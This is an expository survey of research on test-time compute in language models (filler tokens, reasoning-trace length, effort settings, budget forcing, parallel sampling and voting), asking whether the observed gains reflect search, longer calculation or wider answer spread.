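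Early tests on a large language model found no benefit from filler tokens. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced a model's written reasoning with dots on eight multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on some. Written reasoning, by contrast, had raised accuracy on algebra problems from 28% to 43%. They concluded that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of written reasoning.

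*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a transformer can learn to use filler tokens, in this case dots. The main task, 3SUM, asks whether any three items in a list add up to zero, counting only the last digit of the sum. In the list 3, 9, 8, 5, for example, the first three add up to 20, so the answer is yes. The actual items had several digits, and each digit position had to sum to zero in this way. With 12 items, a small four-layer model scored 100% with dots and 66%, close to guessing, without them.

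The model learned to use the filler dots only from demonstrations that split the task into parallel parts by writing out the sum of every pair. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on filler alone, the dots gave no benefit. Demonstrations in which later steps depended on earlier ones didn't teach it to use the dots either.

The use of filler tokens on 3SUM is hard to classify as computation without options. In the procedure Pfau and colleagues had in mind, each dot adds up one pair, the next layer checks whether a third item completes the sum, and the final token checks whether any dot succeeded. This tests many candidates and picks out any that work, so it is reasonable to call it a search. Their experiments showed that the dots held information relevant to the answer, but not that the model followed this exact procedure.

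### Filler in recent models

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that many newer models benefit from filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, he made models answer maths problems immediately, with or without a count such as "1 2 3" after the question. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, adding a count to 300 raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Dots, nonsense Latin and repeating the question worked about as well. The gain was the same when he told the model that the numbers were distractors, so the filler probably didn't work as a hint to try harder.

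More filler did not always improve accuracy. On generated arithmetic, Opus 4.5 rose from 46.8% to 58.7% when the count went up to 100, but fell to 55.5% at 1,000. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler, but rose to 68.3% when Greenblatt repeated the problem instead. He also cautioned that filler might help only with arithmetic, including the arithmetic in word problems.

In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) ran similar tests on 13 models. The results below are for four of them, with a count from 1 to 100 as the filler.

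| Model | Arithmetic without filler | Arithmetic with filler | Four-digit multiplication without filler | Four-digit multiplication with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

It isn't clear which models benefit most. Greenblatt found that weak models gained little, but *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found that smaller models gained more than larger ones, with gains of up to 12 points on general-knowledge and science questions.

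Some of the gain may not come from work on the question. Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions in the model Qwen3-235B from reading any earlier text, including the question, and filler still helped on multiplication without worked examples. They suggest that it may have changed how the model distributes its attention. If so, the extra compute would have improved performance without search or any other calculation on the problem.

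They also speculate that filler might let a model consider several candidate answers internally. After they trained Qwen3-235B with filler, it became more likely to get at least one of eight attempts right, but single attempts hardly improved. More varied answers would be enough to explain this, and they acknowledge having no direct evidence that the network considers several candidates.

### What the dots contain

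In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, using a logit lens, which converts a layer's activations into the words or numbers the model would output if it stopped there. One task was to add the atomic numbers of two elements, such as tungsten (74) and carbon (6). The first number tended to appear at the early filler dots and the second at later ones, with the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers usually still appeared, but the sum did not.

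To check that the model used these values, they took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the activations at the dots from the first question to the second. In the model's ranking of possible answers to the second question, the answer to the first rose from about 96th place to 11th. The model gave it as its answer 13% of the time.

Filler helped most with systems of equations, where it raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61%. The lens showed a single chain of values, each calculated from the one before, in the same order as when the model answered without filler. So the model did the same sort of calculation, spread over more positions. This is good evidence of extra computation without a comparison of options, at least on these tasks. But Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with definite intermediate values and no options to compare, and the lens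 can miss computation that doesn't correspond to words or numbers.

The absence of readable reasoning therefore shows only that the model did not compare options in writing. It may have done a fixed calculation in its layers, as in the equations, or checked many candidates there, as 3SUM seems to require. Lanham and colleagues found a flat curve for one model on eight tasks, which does not show that filler is useless to language models in general.

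### Reasoning by constraints

Even deliberate human reasoning may involve less search than it seems. The online essay *Reasoning is not search* argues that people mostly find constraints on a solution and then look for something that satisfies them. The writer's example is a chess game in which Black had to move a rook to open a line of attack. Most rook moves would have let White give check with the queen and then block the attack with a bishop. Only three avoided this, and the writer chose one that sacrificed the rook.

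A commenter objected that alpha-beta pruning also avoids most of the tree when it considers good moves first. The writer replied that people narrow the options using structure specific to the problem, sometimes structure that is new to them, and that engines examine far more positions. People and engines do find candidates differently, but the example still involves search. Rejecting a rook move because of White's reply requires looking ahead, and the writer still had to choose among the remaining three.

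Sudoku is a better example. If a square's row, column and box already contain eight different digits, the ninth must go in the square. A solver can complete an easy grid by repeating this rule, without trying out any digits, and it fills more squares when it has more time. On a harder grid the rule may not fill every square, and the solver may have to try a digit and see whether it leads to a contradiction, which is search. Dead-end filling in a maze is also reasoning by constraints, because a dead end can't be part of the route.

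### If refinement counts as search

All of these procedures could count as search under the broad definition, which arguably covers even a thermostat. Dead-end filling, for example, keeps narrowing the set of possible routes. But if search is defined that broadly, inferring it from a rising curve shows only that the system used the extra steps.

If refining activations counted as search, a flat curve would also stop being evidence against it. Leela's policy network refines its activations from one layer to the next, so it would count as searching even though extra time never improves its play.

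Most people who read these curves want to know whether a system weighs alternatives by their consequences. Showing that it searches under the broad definition would not answer that question. Mazes with loops help to answer it because they test whether the network can choose between two routes, which Bansal's network mostly could not do.

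## Reasoning models given longer to think

Reasoning models write a long reasoning trace before their final answer, and they often do better when they write more. A model can use this text to carry out a long calculation or to list options and compare them. Sequential scaling means spending more compute on a single trace, so that later steps can build on earlier ones.

### What training rewards

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, give the usual training objective. The model π receives a question *x*, writes a trace *z* and then gives an answer *y*. Training adjusts the model to maximise the average reward

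E[*R*(*x*, *y*)], with *z* drawn from π(*z* | *x*) and *y* drawn from π(*y* | *x*, *z*)

where *R* might be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In practice the model attempts each question many times, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely. Apart from a small reward for keeping to the right format, nothing scores the trace itself. Training therefore favours whatever text tends to come before right answers, which could be a comparison of options, a long sum or a second look at the arithmetic. Many smaller models skip this stage and learn by imitating the traces of a larger reasoning model, which is another case of distillation.

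### Three ways to get a longer trace

Most companies offer an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high. The setting changes more than the model's thinking. Anthropic tells developers that its setting affects every token in a response, including the visible answer and calls to outside tools.

Budget forcing is a cruder way to control how long a model thinks. To shorten a trace, software inserts the marker that ends the thinking early, which makes the model answer. To lengthen one, it replaces the model's own end marker with the word "Wait", and the model continues thinking.

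A researcher can also compare traces of different lengths without controlling how long the model thinks. But models write more about hard questions, which can make longer thinking look harmful. Suppose doubling the trace from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raises accuracy on easy questions from 90% to 95%, and doubling it from 10,000 to 20,000 raises accuracy on hard ones from 30% to 40%. Longer thinking helps with both, but if the traces were pooled, the long ones would be far less accurate.

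Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, sampled five answers to the same question and ranked them by length. This holds the question fixed, but it doesn't settle whether the extra length causes the mistakes. A model may instead make a mistake early on, run into a contradiction, and write several more pages trying to resolve it.

### o1 and s1

The first well-known curve of this kind came from OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which introduced the reasoning model o1. On AIME, an exam for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, while the older GPT-4o averaged 12%. OpenAI also plotted o1's accuracy against the compute it used at test time, on a logarithmic scale, and the points rose steadily. ARC Prize, an organisation that runs reasoning benchmarks, read the chart as a straight line:

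accuracy ≈ *a* + *b* × log(compute)

On such a line, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. If a doubling adds 5 points, going from 40% to 60% takes 16 times the compute.

Fixed calculations could produce a straight line like this without any search, as with multiplication problems of different lengths, if the same number of problems needed 1,000 to 2,000 tokens as needed 2,000 to 4,000, or 4,000 to 8,000.

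OpenAI said that o1 learns to correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one isn't working. But it showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning traces, along with a few full examples, so outsiders could not check how often this happened.

In 2025 academic researchers tried to reproduce the curve as simply as possible. They fine-tuned an existing model on 1,000 questions paired with traces from a reasoning model, called the result s1, and used budget forcing to vary its thinking time. Accuracy rose with thinking time on mathematics problems, including competition problems, and on graduate-level science questions.

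Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that nearly all of the rise in this curve came from cutting answers short. When Wu imposed length limits on three other models, they all showed the same kind of curve, including two that had never trained on long traces. The models with short traces began to lose right answers once the limit was about 100 tokens below what they needed, whereas s1 could sometimes lose two thirds of its output and still answer correctly, since long traces contain a lot of repetition. Cutting an answer short, like stopping someone halfway through a long multiplication, shows only that the model needed the text.

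Adding "Wait" did much less. s1's accuracy rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth, because its answers to the same few problems kept changing. In four other models, between 70% and 99% of answers stayed the same from one "Wait" to the next. The largest gain after two "Wait"s was from 15.6% to 18.9%, equivalent to one problem on the 30-problem test. DeepSeek-V3 mostly repeated its previous response word for word.

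Wu contrasts this with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which improved as it learned to write longer traces during reinforcement learning. That's a real difference, but the R1-Zero curve follows a model through training. Like Jones's training curve for Hex, it can't show what extra compute does for a fixed model.

### Effort curves in 2026

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced with GPT-6.2 Astra, has unusually complete effort curves. The index scores and token counts below come from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* and, for the top row, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Non-reasoning)*. The index combines tests of knowledge work, coding and science. The last two columns come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which tested the model on unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. In one version the model could carry forward only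 the notes it wrote, and in the other OpenAI's software preserved its hidden reasoning from turn to turn.

| Effort | Index score | Output tokens on the index (millions) | ARC-AGI-3, notes only | ARC-AGI-3, reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 12 | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) |
| Low | 43 | 10.3 | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) |
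| High | 55 | 25.6 | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) |

On the index, the score rises by about 11 points per doubling of tokens from low to medium effort, about 6 from medium to high, and about 2 from high to max. So the curve flattens even on a logarithmic scale.

The model scored higher with reasoning off than at low effort, but it also wrote more tokens, so the result is consistent with scores rising with token count. With reasoning off, the model probably worked through some of the problems in its visible answers. Text seems to help whether it appears in the reasoning or in the answer.

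In the games, total cost mostly fell as effort rose. With notes only, max effort cost a little over half as much as medium and scored 24 points higher, presumably because a model that thinks harder on each turn wastes fewer turns. Plotting score against total spending gives something closer to a true returns curve, and between these two settings that curve falls as spending rises. The curve for the version with preserved reasoning is flat because the model had almost no room to improve, as with Stockfish when nearly every game is a draw.

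ARC Prize also ran Astra in a setup where it could write and run its own code, and it wrote search algorithms, including a maze solver for one game. The search in those runs took place in code that the model had written, and the scores in the table come from setups where it could not run code.

Token counts don't compare well across models either. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra at max effort matched the index score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 while using about a third as many output tokens. If tokens measured search, Fable would have searched about three times as much for the same result.

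### Which tasks benefit

In 2025 a Microsoft team compared four conventional models with five reasoning models on eight kinds of task. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, found gains everywhere, but of very different sizes. These are the averages for two of OpenAI's models and two others:

| Task | GPT-4o (conventional) | o1 (reasoning) | Llama 3.1 405B (conventional) | DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) |
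|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 13.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 81.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.3% | 73.3% | 2.7% | 56.0% |
| Graduate-level science | 48.1% | 76.7% | 47.7% | 73.0% |
| Questions about a maze | 45.1% | 80.0% | 56.5% | 47.5% |

3SAT asks for a set of true-or-false values that satisfies a list of conditions, and the obvious way to find one is to try values and backtrack. The large gain there is what one would expect if reasoning models search. But the gain on AIME is nearly as large, and many of its problems call for a long derivation. On the maze questions, R1 did worse than Llama. (These are comparisons between different models, so training as well as thinking time could account for any of them.)

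The gains also shrank as problems got harder, and a long trace was sometimes a sign that the model was struggling. On the science questions, the reasoning models used more tokens on chemistry and biology but did worse on them.

Thinking can improve accuracy even on factual recall, which should leave little room for search or calculation. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that switching thinking on raised GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, from 20.1% to 41.4%. The reasoning traces averaged only 477 tokens, and thinking for longer than that helped little. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy also rose, from 12.6% to 22.4%, but its rate of wrong answers rose from 29.1% to 48.1%. It seems to have scored higher partly by attempting questions it would otherwise have declined.

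### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which longer reasoning would hurt performance, after finding no such effect on ordinary arithmetic tests. Their results therefore show that longer reasoning can hurt, but provide little evidence of how often it does.

In their simplest task, they tell the model that it has an apple and an orange, add some irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and ask how many fruits it has. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no thinking, but its accuracy fell to around 85% to 90% with longer traces when the distractions were mathematical. With five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest traces to 30% on its longest, but only when it chose how long to think. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. Models often reached the simple answer in their traces and then went back to the distractions.

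Another version made a trivial question look like a famous puzzle. One such question gave the odds that two people in a room share a birthday and then asked how many rooms there were. The models recognised the birthday paradox and began applying its solution. Adding distractions helped o3, apparently because they made the paradox harder to recognise. A model can therefore write at length while only carrying out a learned response to a familiar-looking question.

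The logic puzzles, in which the model must work out from a list of clues which person has which job, house and so on, are the most interesting case for the question of search. The largest grid has 64 cells, so at about 100 tokens per deduction it needs about 6,400 tokens, well within the limits. When Gema and colleagues set the thinking budget, the results were mixed, and some models improved with a larger budget. When the models chose their own length, the longer answers to the same puzzle were less accurate. In the shortest traces the models worked steadily through the clues, while in the longest they tried one configuration after another and repeatedly questioned deductions they had already made.

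So accuracy was lowest for the traces that looked most like search, which means that signs of search in a trace need not come with higher accuracy. This doesn't show that searching caused the errors, since a model that has already gone wrong has more reason to try alternatives.

### Wider spread instead of better reasoning

Ghosal and colleagues used budget forcing on three small models distilled from DeepSeek R1. On school arithmetic problems, the smallest model scored 82.2% with its normal thinking, which averaged 385 tokens. Its score rose to 87.3% when forcing extended its thinking to 1,100 tokens, but fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000 tokens.

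"Does Thinking More Always Help?" argues that even the initial rise in accuracy doesn't come from better reasoning. On this account, adding "Wait" to prolong the model's thinking makes its answers more varied. If its usual answer is wrong, more variety means it sometimes hits the right one by luck. With too much variety, it rarely answers correctly.

In an invented example, the right answer to each of two questions is 50, and the examiner accepts anything within 1 of it. The model's answers follow a bell curve centred on 53 for the first question, so it is usually wrong, and on 50 for the second. Extra thinking widens both curves without moving their centres.

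| Standard deviation of the answers | Accuracy, centred on 53 | Accuracy, centred on 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 68% |
| 2 | 14% | 38% |
| 3 | 16% | 26% |
| 5 | 13% | 16% |
| 10 | 8% | 8% |

On the first question, accuracy rises sevenfold and then falls, although the model's best guess never improves. Ghosal and colleagues use a smoother version in which the reward is also a bell curve. If *d* is the distance between the two centres and *s* is the sum of the two variances, the average reward is

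exp(−*d*² / 2*s*) / √(2π*s*)

(Here π is the number.) This is highest when *s* = *d*², so widening helps until the spread roughly matches the size of the error.

As evidence, the researchers sampled many answers after each "Wait" and measured their entropy, which is zero if the model always gives the same answer and grows as the answers spread out. On the arithmetic problems, entropy rose from 0.23 to 2.79 by about 6,100 tokens, which fits the later fall in accuracy well.

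Widening explains the early rise less well. The last column shows that it lowers accuracy wherever the model's usual answer is right, and this model was right 82% of the time to begin with. To reach 87.3% by widening alone, it would have had to correct more than a quarter of its wrong answers by luck without losing any right ones. That much luck is hard to believe, because arithmetic problems have many possible wrong answers. More likely, the model finished or corrected some calculations at first, and widening became the main effect later. The experiment also covers only models of up to 8 billion parameters, which had presumably never been trained to continue after a long series of "Waits". Looped networks can fail to use extra loops for the same reason.

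### Backtracking and checking in the text

The best direct sign of search in a trace is that the model proposes an idea, tests it and abandons it for another. In one of OpenAI's published examples, o1 does this repeatedly while working on a cipher. It considers subtracting letter values, combining them and laying one word over another, and it drops most of these ideas, so "search" seems a fair description of the text.

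In *Stream of Search* (2024), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues deliberately trained models to search in text. They used Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They wrote simple search programs, converted the programs' runs into text, including the dead ends, and trained a small transformer on the result. It solved about half of new problems, while a model trained only on the correct solutions solved about a quarter, so examples of mistakes and recovery were evidently more useful than correct solutions alone.

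It is harder to establish whether such habits cause the gains in reasoning models, because a model might pick them up as it gets better at mathematics. Gandhi and another group of colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025) by giving two small models, Qwen and Llama, the same reinforcement learning on Countdown. Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen's text already showed four habits more often than Llama's did: checking results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backward from the target.

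They then trained a fresh copy of Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning, and it caught up with Qwen. Llama did about as well when the examples reached wrong answers, so it wasn't just learning solutions. Examples filled with meaningless text of the same length did not help. This is good evidence that the improvement came from the content of the trace rather than from length alone.

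This evidence comes from one game, though, and Countdown almost forces the player to try things. Two of the four habits, setting subgoals and working backward, also don't require the model to compare options. And the researchers intervened before training, so they showed that the habits help a model learn, but not that a trained model's accuracy rises with thinking time because it backtracks more.

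### Separating the three explanations

A rising effort curve is weak evidence of search by itself, because a model would produce one whether it was searching, doing a longer serial calculation or spreading its answers more widely. Budget-forcing curves are even weaker evidence, because most of their rise comes from interrupting the model and much of their fall from pushing it far past its usual length. The model's written reasoning provides better evidence, which is strongest on puzzles like Countdown, where trying candidates is the natural method.

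Spreading is the easiest to rule out. An experimenter could ask the same question 50 times at each length and record the most common answer. In the invented example, the centre stays at 53 however long the model thinks. If a model's most common answer changes from wrong to right, the model has done more than spread its guesses. The experimenter has to check each question separately, because a benchmark average can hide opposite trends. *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (Wang, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports such a mixture in experiments that varied the number of separate answers instead of the length of one. Accuracy rose on some questions, fell on others and stayed flat on many.

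An experimenter could separate search from serial calculation by varying the number of steps in the solution independently of the number of plausible wrong turns. A long sum has many steps but no wrong turns. Adding a useless number to a Countdown puzzle adds wrong turns without changing the solution. If a model needs a longer trace as wrong turns are added, while the solution stays the same length, it is probably trying them. The test could miss a model whose heuristics are good enough to steer it past the wrong turns, because its search would be very short.

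Editing the trace would be a more direct test, as when Bush and colleagues edited the Sokoban network's plan. A reasoning model takes its own trace as input while generating the rest, so an experimenter can stop it after it has tried two approaches, swap their recorded results, and let it continue. A model that chooses by comparing those results should now choose the other approach. If its choice doesn't change, either it detected the swap or the written comparison did not determine its choice.

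## Many independent attempts compared with one long one

A language model can also use more compute by answering the same question many times. In parallel sampling, each attempt starts from the question alone, without access to the others. The attempts differ because the model picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it computes. Performance can rise substantially with more attempts, although the model's process for each one stays the same.

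### Coverage

Coverage, or pass@*k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. Suppose that each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*. It fails with probability 1 − *p*, and because the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

coverage = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

| Attempts | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.01 |
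|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% |
| 2 | 75% | 2% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 9.6% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99.996% |

So the same process gives a curve that is flat after ten attempts on one problem and still climbing after a hundred on another. Benchmarks mix easy and hard problems, and Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, warn against putting the average success rate into the formula. For the two problems here, using the average success rate of 25.5% would give 95% coverage after ten attempts, but the actual coverage is 55%.

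*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea, using up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Going from one attempt to 10,000 raised the share of programming contest problems solved by Gemma-2B, a small model, from 0.02% to 7.1%. The even smaller Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on a set of mathematics problems. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system of the time solved 43% with one. The Pythia models solved none of the programming contest problems even with 10,000 attempts, as the formula would predict if *p* was zero or extremely small.

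Brown and colleagues found that coverage often rose smoothly over several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, noticed something odd about this. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially. Averaged over a benchmark, though, performance followed a much slower power law:

−log(coverage) ≈ *a* × *k*^(−*b*)

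The average share of unsolved problems falls more slowly than exponentially because a benchmark mixes easy and hard problems. Suppose that *p*, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the benchmark. The average share still unsolved after *k* attempts is then the integral of (1 − *p*)^*k* from 0 to 1, which is 1/(*k* + 1). After 9 attempts, 10% remain, and after 99 attempts, 1% remain. The chance that any one problem remains unsolved falls exponentially with *k*, but the problems left after *k* attempts are mostly those with *p* below about 1/*k*, which take many more attempts to solve. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that the average share follows a power law when the distribution of *p* follows one near zero. The Pythia models' results on 128 mathematics problems fit this account.

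The shape of a coverage curve therefore depends on how difficulty varies across the benchmark. A long, smooth rise is not evidence that the model uses a better method on its thousandth attempt than on its first.

### Voting and verifying

Majority voting chooses a single answer from many attempts by taking the most common answer. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, a vote is right 65% of the time with 3 attempts, 75% with 11, and 98% with 101. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the same votes are right 35%, 25% and 2% of the time. Voting reduces random error but not systematic error, just as averaging many readings from a badly calibrated thermometer doesn't correct the calibration.

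Voting is noise reduction, and by the definition used here it isn't search. It chooses among several options by how often each one came up, without checking whether any of them would work. It also stops helping fairly soon. When Brown and colleagues went from 100 to 10,000 attempts per mathematics problem with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They selected answers by voting and by two methods that used a reward model, a network trained to score answers, but the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. The model was producing right answers that were too rare to win a vote, and the reward model could not identify them.

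A verifier, such as a proof checker or a suite of tests for a program, can find the correct attempts. A system that draws 250 attempts, tests each one and submits one that passes is searching, even if the model writes every attempt by pure heuristic. The selection happens in code that programmers wrote around the model, as with AlphaGo Zero's tree search. Verifiers can make mistakes. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could pass a program on one run and fail it on another.

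### The independent-attempts baseline

Coverage can rise through luck and repetition alone, which makes that rise a useful baseline. An experimenter can test whether one long chain, in which later steps depend on earlier ones, beats independent attempts that use the same total compute.

A lock with two dials of ten digits each has 100 combinations. Someone who dials at random and forgets every failure has about a 40% chance of opening it within 50 tries. Someone who remembers the failures and never repeats one has a 50% chance. If the lock clicks whenever a dial is in the right place, a person who listens can set one dial at a time and needs at most 20 tries. With six dials, there are a million combinations, but a person who listens needs at most 60 tries.

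All three people do better with more tries, but only the two who use the results of earlier tries beat the baseline. A gain above the baseline therefore shows that later steps use the results of earlier ones. It does not show that the system compares options, because long multiplication also builds on earlier results and would beat any number of separate attempts that each stopped halfway. A model that kept starting over could achieve a gain at or below the baseline without any internal search, though a system with such a gain might still be searching badly.

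A fair comparison gives both sides the same method of selecting an answer and the same amount of compute. If only one side has a perfect verifier, the verifier will inflate that side's results. Equal token counts don't guarantee equal compute, because each new token in a transformer attends to all the earlier ones. Generating 10,000 tokens in one chain therefore takes more compute than generating 10,000 tokens split among ten short chains.

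### Reasoning models that repeat themselves

*Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) found that asking a reasoning model to try again usually did worse than starting afresh. The paper compared independent answers with chains of up to eight answers from the same model. In the chains, the model saw either its last answer or all its previous answers, followed by a prompt such as "Please re-answer."

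The comparison used the 30 problems of AIME 2025 and 167 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. From the independent answers, the most common one was chosen on AIME, and the program that passed the most tests was chosen on LiveCodeBench. Parallel sampling did better than sequential sampling on both benchmarks across several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek R1. On the programming problems, Gemini's performance stayed flat when it could see all its previous answers. On AIME, asking a model to find the problems in its last answer worked less well than telling it to answer again.

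One of three explanations Gu and colleagues tested was that parallel sampling selects among its answers, while a chain submits its last. When they also selected among the answers within each chain, results on AIME did not improve. On LiveCodeBench, the gap narrowed because selection recovered correct programs that the model later broke, but even a perfect judge did not close it.

Another possible cause was the length of the text that a model has to read late in a chain. To test this, up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code were put in front of the question. Length alone evidently did not reduce Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy, which was 62.2% without the code and 63.2% with the longest version. With the best of eight answers, accuracy was 77.8% both times.

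Answers in a chain resembled one another more than independent answers did. Qwen3-14B, for example, answered 147 to an AIME problem whose solution is 735, then repeated the answer in nearly identical text. The researchers also found attention heads in Qwen3-14B that matched the new answer to earlier ones, whether or not those were correct. When Gemini could see all its previous answers, its reasoning became shorter and shorter, eventually averaging under 2,000 tokens. The researchers concluded that too little exploration was a main cause of the performance gap between chained and independent answers.

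The best evidence for this explanation comes from changing the feedback. When a program failed, the researchers gave the model the error messages from all the tests, including the hidden ones that decide the score. These messages gave the model some indication of its progress, and the chains caught up with parallel sampling for two of three models. They still lagged behind for the smallest model, which has 7 billion parameters.

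One weakness is that Gu and colleagues matched the two methods by number of answers, not tokens. A chain whose later answers involve less thinking uses less compute, which may explain some of the gap. They reasonably treat the shorter thinking as a symptom of poor exploration, but their experiments don't separate the effect of exploring less from the effect of using less compute.

The result is also weak evidence about search within an answer, because each answer comes at the end of a long reasoning trace in which the model may well have tried several approaches. The chains fell behind even though the model relied heavily on its earlier answers, which it copied when it should have used them to rule things out.

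### Getting stuck and getting out

Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, found the same problem in a wider range of systems. They call a set of answers an attractor if a chain that enters it is unlikely to leave. They tested three ways of building on earlier answers, using three models and three benchmarks: summarising the last answer before trying again, criticising and revising it, and combining answers from a pool of twelve. Across the 27 combinations, an average of 53.8% of chains were in an attractor within the first four rounds, ranging from 23.3% to 88.7%.

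An attractor is only a problem if the answers in it are wrong. To see how often that happened, the researchers compared pairs of chains that started from the same question and both got stuck. In 15.4% of the pairs, one chain had only wrong answers and the other did not. They estimated from this that escaping bad attractors could raise accuracy by at least 5.8 percentage points.

Switching at random between three different models cut the share of chains that got stuck early by 21.2 points on average. The theory was that an answer that traps one model may not trap another. Coverage rose to about 3.3 points above that of independent attempts. The independent attempts came from the same mixture of models, so variety among the models can't explain the gain, and the chains must have reached some answers by building on earlier ones. With a single model, the chains did not consistently beat independent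 attempts.

Switching models also made the chains more likely to abandon correct answers, so simple mixtures improved coverage but not final accuracy. A version that balanced mixing against relying on the strongest model improved final accuracy by a little over 2 points on two benchmarks. Rance and colleagues did not test the most capable models available, which may get stuck less often.

### Graphs on which one long chain wins

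On some problems, a single long chain does far better than many independent attempts. In *Let Me Think!*, Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of links that formed two separate networks of points, and asked which of two target points was connected to a starting point.

The researchers' hardest networks were rows of junctions. From each junction, a short path and a long path led to the next one, and a third path led to a dead end. They trained small transformers to write out a route before answering. Some learned from examples of the shortest route, and others from examples of depth-first search, which follows a path until it runs out and then goes back to try another.

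The shortest-route models could not see far enough ahead to tell the paths apart, so they did about as well as someone choosing at random. There are three ways to go at the first junction and four at each later one, since the path not taken from the previous junction leads back there. With *d* junctions to get past, the chance of following the shortest route is

1 / (3 × 4^(*d* − 1))

For five junctions this is 1 in 768, and the model's measured success rate was 0.0%. When Mirtaheri and colleagues drew many attempts on a smaller network, performance rose just as the formula for independent attempts predicts. By that formula, about 1,770 attempts are needed for a 90% chance of finding at least one correct route past five junctions, and each additional junction quadruples that number. The depth-first model solved the same networks perfectly with one longer chain.

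The model that won was searching, and its text showed the dead ends it had tried. But the same paper has a case in which the long chain wins without any search. The two networks are plain paths with no junctions, and the starting point is at the end of one of them, so the model only has to follow that path. Under a simplified account of how chains read a graph, the researchers proved that any procedure that looks up fewer than about half the points on a path is right exactly 50% of the time, so voting over such short chains cannot help. Even a very large advantage over independent attempts is therefore evidence only of a long calculation whose steps depend on earlier ones, and the experimenter needs to know whether the task offered any choices before calling it search.

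Larger language models behaved similarly on a network with junctions. Qwen3-32B, s1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek R1 did no better than guessing until they had about 1,000 tokens to think, and voting over several attempts helped only after that point.

### Backtracking on Countdown and Sudoku

In Kanishk Gandhi's first Countdown experiment, a model trained on written-out searches did better than one trained only on correct solutions, but a written-out search is much longer than a solution and so takes more compute to generate. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the model trained on solutions can use the difference in compute for extra attempts.

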